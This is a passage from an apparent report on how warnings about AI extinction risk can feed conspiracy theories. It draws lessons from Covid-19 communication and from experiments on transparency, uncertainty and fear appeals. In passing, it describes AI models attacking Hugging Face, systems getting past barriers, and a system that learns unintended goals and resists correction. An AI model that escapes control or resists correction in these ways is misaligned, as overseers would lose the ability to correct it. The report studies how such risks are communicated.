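Zhao's research on natural disasters suggests that the capacity to cope with a threat might weaken the link between that threat and conspiracy belief. *Coping capacity attenuates the effect of natural disaster risk on conspiracy beliefs* reports three studies. In data from 47,816 people in 67 countries, conspiracy belief was higher where disaster risk was higher and where coping capacity was lower. In an experiment with 400 people, higher risk increased conspiracy belief. A second experiment, with 451 people, also varied coping capacity and found that risk had the largest effect when that capacity was low.

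Zhao and van Prooijen, in *Conspiracy! Why lack of capacity will make one believe just about anything*, conclude that countries with a high risk of disasters could reduce conspiracy belief to the level in low-risk countries by preparing well. VU Amsterdam's *A sense of threat fuels belief in conspiracy theories* (2026) presents this as an effect of confidence in the government's ability to handle disasters. This is sensible, because preparations can reassure only people who know about them and believe they will work. But the experiment varied the capacity to cope, and trust in government might have a separate effect.

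Engineers know how to build houses that survive most earthquakes, and officials can reassure people by showing them those houses. Nobody has a proven method for controlling AI systems much more capable than people, so no government can honestly offer the same reassurance about extinction. But governments can prepare for smaller accidents, such as another attack like the one on Hugging Face in July. If the disaster findings apply to AI, showing people those preparations might make them less inclined to look for a culprit.

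### From a shopping app to human extinction

The participants in Zhao's app experiments read about a shopping assistant or a banking chatbot, not a warning of catastrophe, so the results may not apply to warnings about extinction.

A typical catastrophe warning describes an AI system that acts without human instruction and pursues goals that people don't share. These are extreme versions of the two features that increased conspiracy belief in every experiment. Their effects also seemed roughly additive, since no experiment clearly showed, across its whole sample, that the effect of one feature depended on the other. If these effects carry over to extinction warnings, a speaker couldn't remove their cause without giving up the warning, because the two features are its main content.

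People are likely to come to see AI as more autonomous even if nobody issues another warning. In the 2025 paper's survey, Americans rated AI's autonomy at 3.66 out of 7 on average. Since then, the Hugging Face attack has given people a real reason to rate it higher.

The motives are less similar. A company that designs an app for its own benefit does it for money, but a company that deliberately caused human extinction would kill its own executives and customers. Believers therefore have to supply a stranger motive, like the plan to replace humanity in the Natural News story about data centers, and many listeners may not believe it. The hoax theory doesn't need a strange motive, because inventing a danger could bring money or power. The app experiments weren't designed to measure whether warnings encourage the hoax theory.

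Another difference is that participants had never heard of ShopWise. They had no opinion about its makers, no politician had called it a hoax, and no one with a reputation was warning them about it. Someone hearing a real warning may already have strong feelings about Altman, Musk or Trump, and those feelings could easily matter more than how autonomous the AI sounds. Zhao and colleagues also note that their participants, recruited online, probably knew more about digital technology than many other people.

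So the experiments give some reason to think that a catastrophe warning will make a few listeners more open to the idea of a plot, but we can't estimate from them how many or for how long. A better experiment would give one group a real catastrophe warning, another an equally frightening article about an asteroid, and a third a neutral article about AI. Researchers would ask separately about worry and about belief in recklessness, planned harm and hoaxes, immediately and a few weeks later. If fear alone is enough, the asteroid article should also make people more suspicious of secret plots in general. If only the AI warning has an effect, the likely reason is that it involves a group of people to blame.

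## What did the Covid-19 pandemic show about warnings that lost or kept trust?

The Covid-19 pandemic is the best recent record of what happens when experts warn the public about a catastrophe. Scientists and officials issued warnings almost daily from early 2020, and within weeks conspiracy theorists began working them into their narratives. Scientists and officials sometimes made this easier by overstating what they knew or not disclosing an interest of their own, but it also happened when they had acted openly.

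### The reversal on masks

In February 2020, American hospitals were running short of masks. On 27 February the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, tweeted that it didn't currently recommend masks to prevent infection. The same week Surgeon General Jerome Adams, the government's chief spokesman on health, told the public to "STOP BUYING MASKS!" because they were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching #Coronavirus". In the same tweet, he warned that health workers who couldn't get masks would be at risk (quoted in Axios, *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy*, 2020).

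Many readers wondered why a mask would protect a nurse but not a shopper. There are reasonable answers, such as that nurses learn to fit their masks properly and spend hours beside infected people, but the tweet didn't give any. Officials were also trying to protect supplies. Ramjee, Pollack and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Face Mask Guidance During a Pandemic*, report that CDC officials thought their advice might discourage stockpiling and save hospital-grade masks for health workers. That was a good reason to ask people not to buy masks, but not to tell them that masks didn't work.

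On 3 April the CDC recommended that everyone wear cloth face coverings in public. Michigan Public (2020) reported that, according to Adams's office, he had been following the advice of the CDC and the World Health Organization (WHO) in February, and scientists had since learned more about how people without symptoms spread the virus. The evidence really had changed. A cloth mask mainly stops its wearer from infecting other people, so wearing one matters much more if people can be infectious without knowing it.

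Critics didn't accept this explanation. The Ron Paul Institute's *The US Government's Shady Mask Advice* concluded that officials had misled people "in either March or April, or even both times", and that nobody should trust the government's medical experts. That conclusion overlooks the possibility that officials were honest both times and learned something in between. But Adams had made that harder to believe by stating the February advice with so much certainty. More elaborate stories followed. *Plandemic*, a film that spread widely online in May 2020, included a claim that wearing a mask activates the wearer's own virus.

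The damage to trust is hard to measure. Ramjee and colleagues analysed 1.1 million American tweets about masks from March to June 2020. Words that their software associates with trust were becoming more common before the CDC changed its advice, and declined afterwards. They also declined in May 2021, when the CDC told vaccinated people that they could stop wearing masks. But counting words is a crude method, because sarcastic tweets can use trusting words, and trust expressed in a tweet about masks may not be trust in the CDC. Many people also followed the 2020 advice to wear masks. In a national survey under way at the time, the share who said they wore them rose by 12 percentage points.

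*COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* (Laurent-Simpson, 2023) examined comments on the CDC's Facebook page from April 2020. Many commenters had done their own research and judged the agency by whether it agreed with them. Those who were sure that masks worked distrusted the CDC because it had advised against masks in February, and those who were sure that masks didn't work distrusted it because it recommended them in April, so no advice in April could have satisfied both groups.

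### The Lancet statement

On 18 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in The Lancet, a leading medical journal, condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that Covid-19 does not have a natural origin". At the time, the virus's closest known genetic relatives were bat viruses, which suggested a natural origin. But nobody had found an animal that passed it to people, and no independent investigator had examined the records of the laboratories in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the outbreak began.

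The statement applied the same label to several different ideas. Some people claimed that China had deliberately released the virus as a weapon, which is a conspiracy theory. Others suspected only that a researcher had caught it by accident. That was an open scientific question, and the shared label made it sound like a fantasy.

They also declared that they had "no competing interests". The British zoologist Peter Daszak had organised the statement. He was president of EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had funded and carried out coronavirus research with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. U.S. Right to Know's *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force* describes emails showing that Daszak drafted the text. U.S. Right to Know campaigns against the kind of research EcoHealth supported, but The Lancet later accepted that readers needed to know more.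 In June 2021 it published a long statement of Daszak's interests and removed him from its inquiry into the origin of the virus, according to Times Higher Education's *Under-fire Lancet admits conflict of interest on lab-leak letter* (2021). His was hardly a borderline case, since he might have shared some of the blame if the virus had come from the Wuhan institute, though the journal noted that people may disagree about what counts as a competing interest.

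People who suspected a cover-up now had a documented example of a scientist steering the discussion without disclosing what he had at stake. This doesn't show that the virus came from a laboratory, since Daszak could have had a conflict of interest and still been right.

Official bodies still disagree about the virus's origin. In January 2025 the CIA judged a laboratory origin more likely, but with low confidence. In June 2025 the WHO's expert group said the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident because China hadn't provided the information it had asked for. The White House's public position is much more certain than the CIA's, and its *Lab Leak* (2025) presents a laboratory leak as the virus's true origin. Times of Oman's *White House reignites COVID lab-leak debate* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House accused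 Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known scientific adviser during the pandemic, of having pushed a "preferred narrative" of natural origin. The US government's official position is now an idea that 27 scientists dismissed as a conspiracy theory in 2020, although the evidence hasn't settled the question.

### Event 201

On 18 October 2019, about two months before doctors in Wuhan noticed the first cases, 15 leaders from business, government and public health met in New York to practise responding to a pandemic. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran the exercise with the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation. In the scenario, a new coronavirus spread from pig farms in Brazil and killed 65 million people. The participants included George Gao, the head of China's disease control agency, and Avril Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA.

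The organisers of the Event 201 pandemic exercise hid very little. Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Event 201* lists the players, organisers and funding source, and anyone could watch the livestream. On 24 January 2020 the conspiracy website InfoWars nevertheless ran a headline saying that the Gates Foundation and others had "PREDICTED UP TO 65 MILLION DEATHS VIA CORONAVIRUS". The same day, the Center's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise* (2020) pointed out that the exercise was never a prediction and that the imaginary virus differed from the real one. FactCheck.org's *New Coronavirus Wasn’t ‘Predicted’ In Simulation* also explained that a patent InfoWars had linked to the story was for a vaccine against a chicken virus.

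These corrections were quick and accurate, but the story kept growing. InfoWars had written only about a prediction. By December 2021, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became US health secretary in 2025, was citing the exercise as evidence that officials had known a pandemic was coming or had already begun, according to the fact-checker Science Feedback. Johns Hopkins had also published a fictional scenario in 2017 about a pandemic that begins in 2025, to help health officials practise communication. According to Science Feedback, an Instagram video in January 2024 presented that scenario as proof that "they already have the pandemic planned".

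Knowing that the Center had already run three similar exercises, and that experts had expected a pandemic for years, makes the timing of Event 201 look less suspicious than it does at first. If people regularly rehearse for a disaster that eventually happens, one rehearsal will probably come shortly before it. A coronavirus was also an unsurprising choice, because the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS had both produced deadly outbreaks since 2002.

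Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the main donor to AI safety work, also paid for the Event 201 pandemic exercise. An ordinary explanation is that its founders wanted to prevent global catastrophes and thought pandemics and AI were among the most likely. But a conspiracy believer who wants to link both warnings to one hidden group can point to a real grant.

### The "Great Reset"

In June 2020 the World Economic Forum, which brings business and political leaders together each year in Davos, launched a campaign called the Great Reset. The Forum's founder, Klaus Schwab, called the pandemic a "rare but narrow window of opportunity" to remake the world's economies. Most of the proposals were familiar, such as greener investment and companies that serve workers and communities as well as shareholders. Schwab and a co-author published a book about them that July.

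The story spread most widely in November, when people began sharing a clip of the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, telling a United Nations meeting that the pandemic was an opportunity for a reset. In the conspiracy version, a global elite had planned or exaggerated the pandemic to abolish private property and control everyone's lives. Believers also found a video the Forum had made in 2016, which predicted that by 2030 "You'll own nothing. And you'll be happy." The line came from an essay by the Danish politician Ida Auken, who said she had meant to start a discussion about a possible future, not to describe her ideal one.

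The Forum didn't hide its campaign, and some of the criticism was reasonable. People who had lost their jobs or couldn't visit dying relatives had good reason to dislike hearing that the disaster was an opportunity. They could also object to an unelected organisation of wealthy people proposing to redesign the economy. But the Forum's involvement in Event 201 made it easier to confuse exploiting the pandemic with causing it, because the same organisation had apparently rehearsed the pandemic and then announced what should follow.

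These four cases became famous because conspiracy theorists used them, so we can't use them to estimate how often honest warnings avoid being used that way. They also don't show what would have happened if Adams or Daszak had been more open, which we would need experiments to learn.

### What openness costs

Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) ran the most directly relevant study, *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*. They recorded their predictions in advance, then ran experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half of them Danes and half Americans. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a Covid-19 vaccine. Others read messages that openly described its features, favourable in some versions and unfavourable in others.

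People who learned about a vaccine's drawbacks trusted the health authorities more but were less willing to take the vaccine. That reluctance matters because a delayed vaccination can lead to a death in a pandemic. The vague messages didn't make people more willing to be vaccinated, and they lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Petersen argues in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* that people who hear a vague message sense that someone may be misleading them. He also thinks the hesitation that openness causes is easier to deal with because people have a reason for it. Someone who worries about blood clots can ask how common they are, but someone who thinks the authorities are lying won't believe the answer. This is plausible, though an experiment in which people read a single message can't show that the extra trust lasts or eventually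 makes up for the lost vaccinations.

The vague messages are important to the design because they test whether reassurance persuades people, as officials who hesitate to mention side effects usually assume. In these experiments it didn't, so those officials would have lost trust without persuading people.

In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) compared one-sided official messages with balanced ones. The balanced messages described benefits and risks, stated how good the evidence was and what remained uncertain, and corrected likely misunderstandings in advance.

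The first experiment took place in April 2021 with British adults under 50 who hadn't yet had a Covid-19 vaccine. The one-sided text came from the National Health Service and described the vaccines as safe and effective. Among the 1,959 people who read either this text or the fully balanced one, trust in the information averaged 5.28 out of 7 for the one-sided text and 5.39 for the balanced one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The two groups were also about equally willing to be vaccinated.

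The second experiment surveyed 1,034 British adults about building a new nuclear power plant. This time, people who read the balanced text trusted the information more than those who read the one-sided text (4.92 against 4.70), and they also had more trust in whoever had produced it (4.63 against 4.35). Both differences were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation. But people who read the one-sided text were more supportive of the plant.

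Kerr and colleagues think the two results differ because of what people believed beforehand. In both experiments, the balanced text gained trust mainly among people who were neutral or sceptical about the subject. Most participants already favoured the vaccines, while opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided, so the nuclear power experiment had more sceptics to win over. In the vaccine experiment, the 14% who were most enthusiastic trusted the one-sided text slightly more.

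This matters for keeping warnings out of conspiracy narratives, because people who already distrust a warning are presumably the most likely to see a plot in it. A speaker who tests a message on supporters could easily conclude that balance is unnecessary. However, Kerr and colleagues measured trust, not conspiracy belief. They also changed several things about the text at once, so we can't tell which changes helped.

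### Admitting uncertainty

Experts often worry that people will see an admission of uncertainty as a sign of incompetence. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with a total of 4,249 people. In the first, participants read about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying the true figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

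The table combines the four experiments and shows how much each way of expressing uncertainty changed trust, in standard deviations, compared with giving the estimate alone.

| | Range of numbers | Words such as "could be higher or lower" |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

Giving a range did little harm to trust, and a vague sentence about uncertainty did a good deal more. Perhaps readers of the vague sentence learn that they should doubt the number, but not by how much. When the number was a contested migration figure, uncertainty had a similar effect whatever people thought about immigration.

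The researchers then tried a range on the live BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. All saw a rate of 3.9%, and some also saw a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. Those who saw the range noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as the other readers did. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, found much the same for Covid-19 statistics among 10,519 people. A range slightly lowered trust in the number but not in the source.

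Experts should be cautious about relying on ranges to convey uncertainty. In the second of the four online experiments, making the range four times as wide hardly changed how uncertain people thought the unemployment figure was. Without any context, they probably couldn't tell a wide range from a narrow one.

These studies are about facts already measured, but Stedtnitz and colleagues tested something closer to a forecast. In December 2020 they told 2,165 people how safe and effective an imaginary Covid-19 vaccine was expected to be, with or without a range. Giving the range didn't reduce people's belief in the figures or their willingness to be vaccinated. When participants then learned that the vaccine had done worse than expected, though still within the range, those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine. The mask reversal might have done less damage if officials had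 said in February that the evidence was thin and their advice might change.

But emphasising uncertainty can also mislead. In 2025 the CDC changed its website from saying that vaccines don't cause autism to saying that a link couldn't be ruled out. Extensive research has found no link, so the new text suggested much more doubt than the evidence supports. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old text, the new text or neither. People who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, trusted the authority behind the text less and were more open to conspiracy theories.

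This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the ranges that van der Bles and colleagues used came from real statistics. The best policy is probably to express as much uncertainty as there is. For AI, that rules out both presenting extinction as certain and answering every question with "nobody knows".

### Politics and results

Better messages might not have saved trust in the American health authorities. Ramjee and colleagues cite polls that put trust in the CDC at 71% in 2017 and 50% in 2022. Bad communication doesn't easily explain why trust fell much more among Republicans than among Democrats. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in scientists rose from 14% in April 2020 to 38% in late 2023, while among Democrats it stayed below 15%. Both groups had heard much the same advice from the same agencies. But they listened to different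 politicians and felt differently about restrictions such as closed schools and businesses, which probably mattered more than how the CDC worded its messages.

Some people were also suspicious before the pandemic. *Conspiratorial thinking as a precursor to opposition to COVID-19 vaccination* uses surveys of Americans that began in September 2018, more than a year before Covid-19 appeared. It found that conspiratorial thinking came before opposition to the vaccines, so messages about the pandemic could not have caused the conspiratorial thinking that people already showed in 2018.

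Results seem to have changed other people's minds. Joi (2026), in *Major study suggests transparent communication is key to vaccine uptake*, describes research in The Lancet that followed 1.1 million people. Many of those who hesitated worried that the vaccines were new or might not be safe or effective, and a lot of them got vaccinated once more evidence was available. The headline credits transparent communication, but Health Policy Watch notes that the researchers didn't test any communication efforts. People may simply have been reassured by seeing their friends and relatives get vaccinated and stay healthy.

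*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 vaccine-hesitant people, and almost 35% reported that what scientists and politicians said about Covid-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Most of this group blamed communication they couldn't understand, and about 61% felt that important information was missing. But people aren't always good at identifying why they changed their minds, and they may find it less embarrassing to blame a confusing official than a rumour on Facebook. About two-thirds of the hesitant people surveyed also didn't report that these messages had made them more sceptical.

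### How well the comparison with AI holds up

The lesson of the Lancet case applies almost unchanged to AI, because many people who warn about AI also have interests to declare. An AI company's employee who dismissed all talk of regulatory capture as a conspiracy theory without mentioning their shares would repeat Daszak's mistake.

The mask case applies too, because people who think extinction is likely may be tempted to simplify the evidence for the public's own good, as Adams did. If an AI safety group hid a reassuring test result to keep people worried, and a journalist found out, the group's critics could cite it for years. The Great Reset shows the risk of describing AI as both a mortal danger and a wonderful chance to introduce policies one already wanted.

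Event 201 is less encouraging, because its organisers did most things right. AI researchers also write scenarios and run exercises, and if something resembling one of them happens, people will probably claim that the researchers planned it, however carefully they publish their work. Openness didn't stop the conspiracy story about Event 201, but it let FactCheck.org use public records to refute the story within days. That helped anyone willing to check, and openness probably can't achieve more than that.

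The experiments are harder to apply to AI companies. Petersen and colleagues measured trust in health authorities, which recommended the vaccines but didn't make them. An AI company is warning about its own product, and being open about the danger doesn't explain why the company keeps building it. AI companies also start with much less trust than the CDC did, since most Americans already distrust the companies' leaders. The experiments suggest ways for a fairly trusted source to avoid losing trust, but it isn't clear that the same methods would help a distrusted source gain it.

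AI warnings also differ from vaccine messages in what they ask of the public. Vaccination is a personal decision, but individuals can't protect themselves from an uncontrolled AI system, so campaigners mostly want support for laws. That makes Kerr and colleagues' experiment on nuclear power the closer match. If its results apply to AI, campaigners who explain the weaknesses in their case will be slightly more credible to sceptics but win less support for regulation. Someone trying to pass a law next month might reasonably reject that trade-off, but someone who expects to be warning people for the next decade should probably accept it.

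The biggest difference between the pandemic and an AI catastrophe is the evidence available. During the pandemic, people could follow the number of deaths every day, and many knew someone who was ill. This didn't convince everyone, but it made it very hard to keep claiming that the virus didn't exist. AI catastrophe is a forecast, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face can show only that some of the dangers are real. They can't show that a much more capable system would kill everyone, and if one did, nobody would be left to learn from it.

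Nearer-term forecasts can be checked sooner, which puts the forecaster's credibility at risk. If no swarm of AI agents has taken over the internet by September 2027, critics will quote Amodei's warning that this could happen within a year. The experiment by Stedtnitz and colleagues suggests that he will lose less credibility if people remember his warning as a possibility rather than a prediction.

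If governments and companies slow AI down and no catastrophe follows, some people will conclude that there was never any danger, and the warnings could look like a hoax. Health officials faced the same problem with lockdowns, but they could compare countries and cities that had acted at different times. Nobody will be able to make such a comparison for human extinction, because there is no other world where people ignored the warning.

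## Which ways of wording a warning keep it credible?

Researchers and campaigners have tested many messages about AI risk, but they mostly asked which ones people found worrying or persuasive. None of the tests described below reported whether a wording made people more likely to believe in a plot. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) came closest. It lists "conspiracies" among the 19 outcomes measured, but doesn't explain the question or report the answers. The data are public, so somebody could check the answers.

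Until somebody does, advice about wording has to combine evidence about persuasion with research on other dangers and a good deal of judgment.

### Present harms beside future ones

Critics such as Lennard and Kayser-Bril say talk of extinction distracts from harm AI is already doing. An editorial in Nature, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, likewise told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday".

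In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, using 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about either catastrophic risks, immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. They also raised ratings for immediate harm by 0.18 points, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In the third experiment the increases were 0.25 and 0.12, and the increase for immediate harm was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

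One result did suggest that reading about catastrophe distracts people from immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed significance after correction. It did not reappear in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

So reading about extinction doesn't seem to make people care less about present harms, but it could still distract institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't settle how it affects funding and regulators' attention. The argument that it distracts institutions also has weak steps. One version holds that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation, that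 ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry.

A speaker can therefore mention both kinds of harm, but campaigners disagree about how much room to give extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, would give it very little. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans four messages at a time from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about existential risk came last.

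This method only ranks messages against one another. Someone who found all four alarming still had to call one the least compelling, so ranking last doesn't show that a message failed. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

A bigger problem with acting on the ranking is that it can lead campaigners to hide their main reason for campaigning. If they fear extinction but talk only about jobs, because that message does better in tests, they give people who suspect a hidden agenda a real one to point to.

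In July and August 2026, Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women reacted to scripts about AI risk. The most successful script began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children, moved on to the Hugging Face attack and then to possible catastrophes, and ended with specific laws (Engagious, *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026).

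Describing the attack seems to have made the script more persuasive. In the first round, the script told people to worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei were worried. Liberals found that fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three men with an account of the attack, which most participants hadn't heard of. It reports a "sizable persuasive effect" but gives no figures. Engagious also added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced an unpopular claim that AI makes people dumber with a claim that AI is dehumanizing. Some of the improvement may have come from those changes.

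Starting with present harms could also make a conspiracy theory more believable. When a company replaces its staff with AI, somebody profits, so there is already someone to blame. Trippenbach and colleagues think people worry about AI as part of a wider grievance that the system works against them. That may be why messages about jobs are compelling, but perceived discrimination was also the strongest risk factor for conspiracy belief in the CREST analysis. The openings that mobilise people best could also be the most likely to make them suspect a plot, but nobody has tested this.

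A speaker can at least explain why today's AI harms and catastrophe belong in the same warning. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that today's harms can make other catastrophes more likely or worse. For example, if fake videos make people doubt real ones, a government will find it harder to warn them about an emergency.

### Who intends the harm, and how it would happen

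The warning "AI could destroy humanity" leaves open whether anybody would want that, so listeners have to decide for themselves. Warnings turn into conspiracy theories mainly when people come to see an accident as intended, so it makes sense to say outright that the disaster would be an accident. No experiment has tested whether this helps.

Some AI risks do involve people who mean harm. A terrorist could use AI to make a weapon, and a government could use it to seize power. Engagious' script covered people causing a catastrophe with AI, people using AI to control others, and AI threatening humans by itself. All three are real concerns, but a listener who hears them together could easily combine them into a single story in which powerful people unleash AI on everyone else. It is safer to discuss each separately and say who, if anyone, means harm.

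"Accident" can also sound like an excuse for the companies. Calling people "reckless" is often better, because it blames them for taking a risk without claiming that they want the result.

Speakers also tend to leave out how the disaster would happen. *Why They Disagree* used AI models to break down arguments that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast. The guests left about a third of their causal claims unstated, compared with less than a tenth of their factual ones. Yet people who discuss extinction disagree mainly about causes and forecasts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what current AI can do, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

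If a speaker skips from "companies are building powerful AI" to "everyone dies", a listener may fill in the missing steps with a culprit. Naming the steps leaves less to fill in, but each added detail could turn out to be wrong, and critics can mock a story about swarms of tiny robots even if the general danger is real. A speaker can explain why a system might learn the wrong goal and resist correction, then admit that nobody knows exactly what it would do next.

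Words that suggest AI has feelings are easier to give up. Anthis (2025) ran four experiments in which 2,702 people read about an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. Autonomy made the AI seem more threatening than sentience did. But describing an AI as sentient also made people think it was more autonomous, and this effect was larger than the effect of autonomy on perceived sentience. So a speaker who says that AI will "wake up" or "hate us" probably makes it sound more autonomous. Such phrases don't make the warning more accurate, because the usual argument for the danger doesn't require AI to feel anything.

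References to films are harder to judge. Kayser-Bril complains that AI executives rely more on images from The Terminator and The Matrix than on facts. But after Engagious' script acknowledged the resemblance to science fiction, participants brought up films themselves, and Engagious thinks this gave them a familiar reference point. It may also have given them a story about a cover-up, since one film they mentioned was 2001: A Space Odyssey, in which officials hide the real purpose of a mission from most of its crew.

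### Probabilities and dates

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that, after a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, 89 attendees gave a median estimate of 70% for the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or a severe loss of human power. The paper also mentions a 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A careless speaker could turn either figure into "70% say we're doomed". In a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, most AI researchers gave far lower estimates than the Harvard audience.

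Anyone who quotes a probability should therefore say who gave it, what they were asked and how much they disagreed. Human-IST (2026), a research institute at the University of Fribourg, makes the more basic objection that such numbers give the impression that people can calculate the future. That's fair, because the numbers are only opinions. But without a number, listeners can't tell whether "AI could kill everyone" means a chance of one in a million or nine in ten. A range of estimates with its source is probably the best compromise. In the experiments on official statistics, ranges reduced trust less than vague words did, but those ranges described things that people had measured.

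Predicted dates can also make a warning less credible. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of the Swedish public, found that people's expectations matched neither those of AI catastrophists nor those of enthusiasts. People who thought they knew more about AI tended to expect uncontrollable superintelligence slightly later. A warning that catastrophe is only a few years away may therefore sound implausible to some people who feel best able to judge it.

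A warning without any dates can't be checked. A speaker can instead give a range of years, say that the range assumes companies carry on as they are, and name a result that would change the forecast. If that result arrives and the speaker doesn't revise the forecast, opponents will be right to complain.

### Something people can do

A fear appeal is a message that describes a danger to get people to act. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples totaling 27,372 participants. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.43 when the message told people that they were able to do what it recommended or that doing so would work, and 0.21 when it did neither.

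In 21 samples that allowed a proper comparison, very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones (a difference of −0.05, which could easily be chance). Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no condition in which fear appeals backfired. This counts against one of Trippenbach and colleagues' reasons for not mentioning extinction, which is that reminders of death make people defensive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions from the same theory, and the data supported none of them.

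*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes a long dispute over frightening people, in which opponents argue that it makes them defensive and rarely works. Changing what people do may also be harder than changing what they say. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found mostly favorable effects on attitudes and intentions, but the only study that measured behavior found no difference in how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

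These findings apply to AI only by analogy. About four-fifths of Tannenbaum and colleagues' samples involved health, where people can usually do something to protect themselves. The messages with efficacy statements may also have been better in other ways. And by saying that fear appeals didn't backfire, Tannenbaum and colleagues mean that people didn't turn against the recommended action. A message could persuade people to sign a petition and still leave them suspecting a plot.

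Efficacy might also reduce suspicion, since people in the survey by Zhao and colleagues who said AI made them feel powerless agreed more with conspiracy statements about it (r = .53). But once the researchers accounted for other feelings such as threat, powerlessness didn't help explain why people who saw AI as autonomous were more suspicious.

An ordinary person can't make AI safe, but can ask a legislator to vote for something. That is a single act, and fear appeals worked better for single acts (0.43) than for habits people have to keep up (0.21). Whether or not they worried about catastrophe, Engagious' participants supported six specific policies, including having the Department of Energy test AI systems, making companies report worrying incidents, and requiring a "kill switch". Conservatives liked specific measures better than "more regulation", while some liberals doubted that anyone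 would enforce the rules.

A speaker shouldn't overstate what a safeguard can do. A kill switch, for example, can turn off a company's own computers but may not reach copies of a system running elsewhere. Any request for new laws will look suspicious to people who think the warnings are an excuse for control. A narrow incident-reporting rule gives them less to object to than a call for global governance, so it makes sense to ask for no more power than the danger requires.

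### The two features a warning has to keep

An honest warning has to mention autonomy and conflicting interests, the two features that made people more suspicious of the imaginary apps, but the speaker can choose how to describe them.

In those experiments, the apps that didn't serve their users served a company, which gained from them. An AI system that had escaped human control wouldn't serve its company either, and could kill the people who built it. Explaining this removes the obvious motive for a plot without making the danger sound smaller. It isn't known whether it also makes people less suspicious, but researchers could test that by adding an app that serves nobody's interests.

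A speaker can be exact about how much autonomy AI systems have by saying that some have got past particular barriers and that more capable ones might get past all of them. "AI is out of control" is less accurate because it suggests that every chatbot already acts without human control.

Making AI sound too independent can also hide the human decisions behind a system, as *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* warns. A truthful warning has to mention that people decided to build these systems, connect them to the internet and release them, so it will always include people whom a listener could turn into plotters.

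### One warning, rewritten

The following invented warning has something true behind every sentence, but it could easily become part of a conspiracy theory.

> They are building a mind that wants us gone. Once it wakes up, it will turn on everyone. It has already escaped once. The experts know we only have a few years left. Nothing can stop it.

The opening sentence gives "they" no name and the machine a wish to kill. A replacement could be:

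> AI companies are racing to build systems they may be unable to control. I know of no evidence that any of them wants a disaster, but they are risking one.

This change rests on judgment. It follows from what a conspiracy theory is, but nobody has tested it.

The next sentence needs a cause instead of an awakening:

> Engineers train these systems instead of writing out their goals, so a system can learn to pursue something that nobody intended. A capable enough system might stop people from correcting it, and it wouldn't be working for the company or for the rest of us.

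The advice to avoid "mind" and "wakes up" rests on analogy, because Anthis measured how autonomous and threatening AI seemed to people, not whether they suspected a plot. The advice to explain the cause and to add that the company wouldn't benefit rests on judgment.

"It has already escaped once" is nearly true, but it makes many separate systems sound like one creature. It also leaves out the details that would let someone check:

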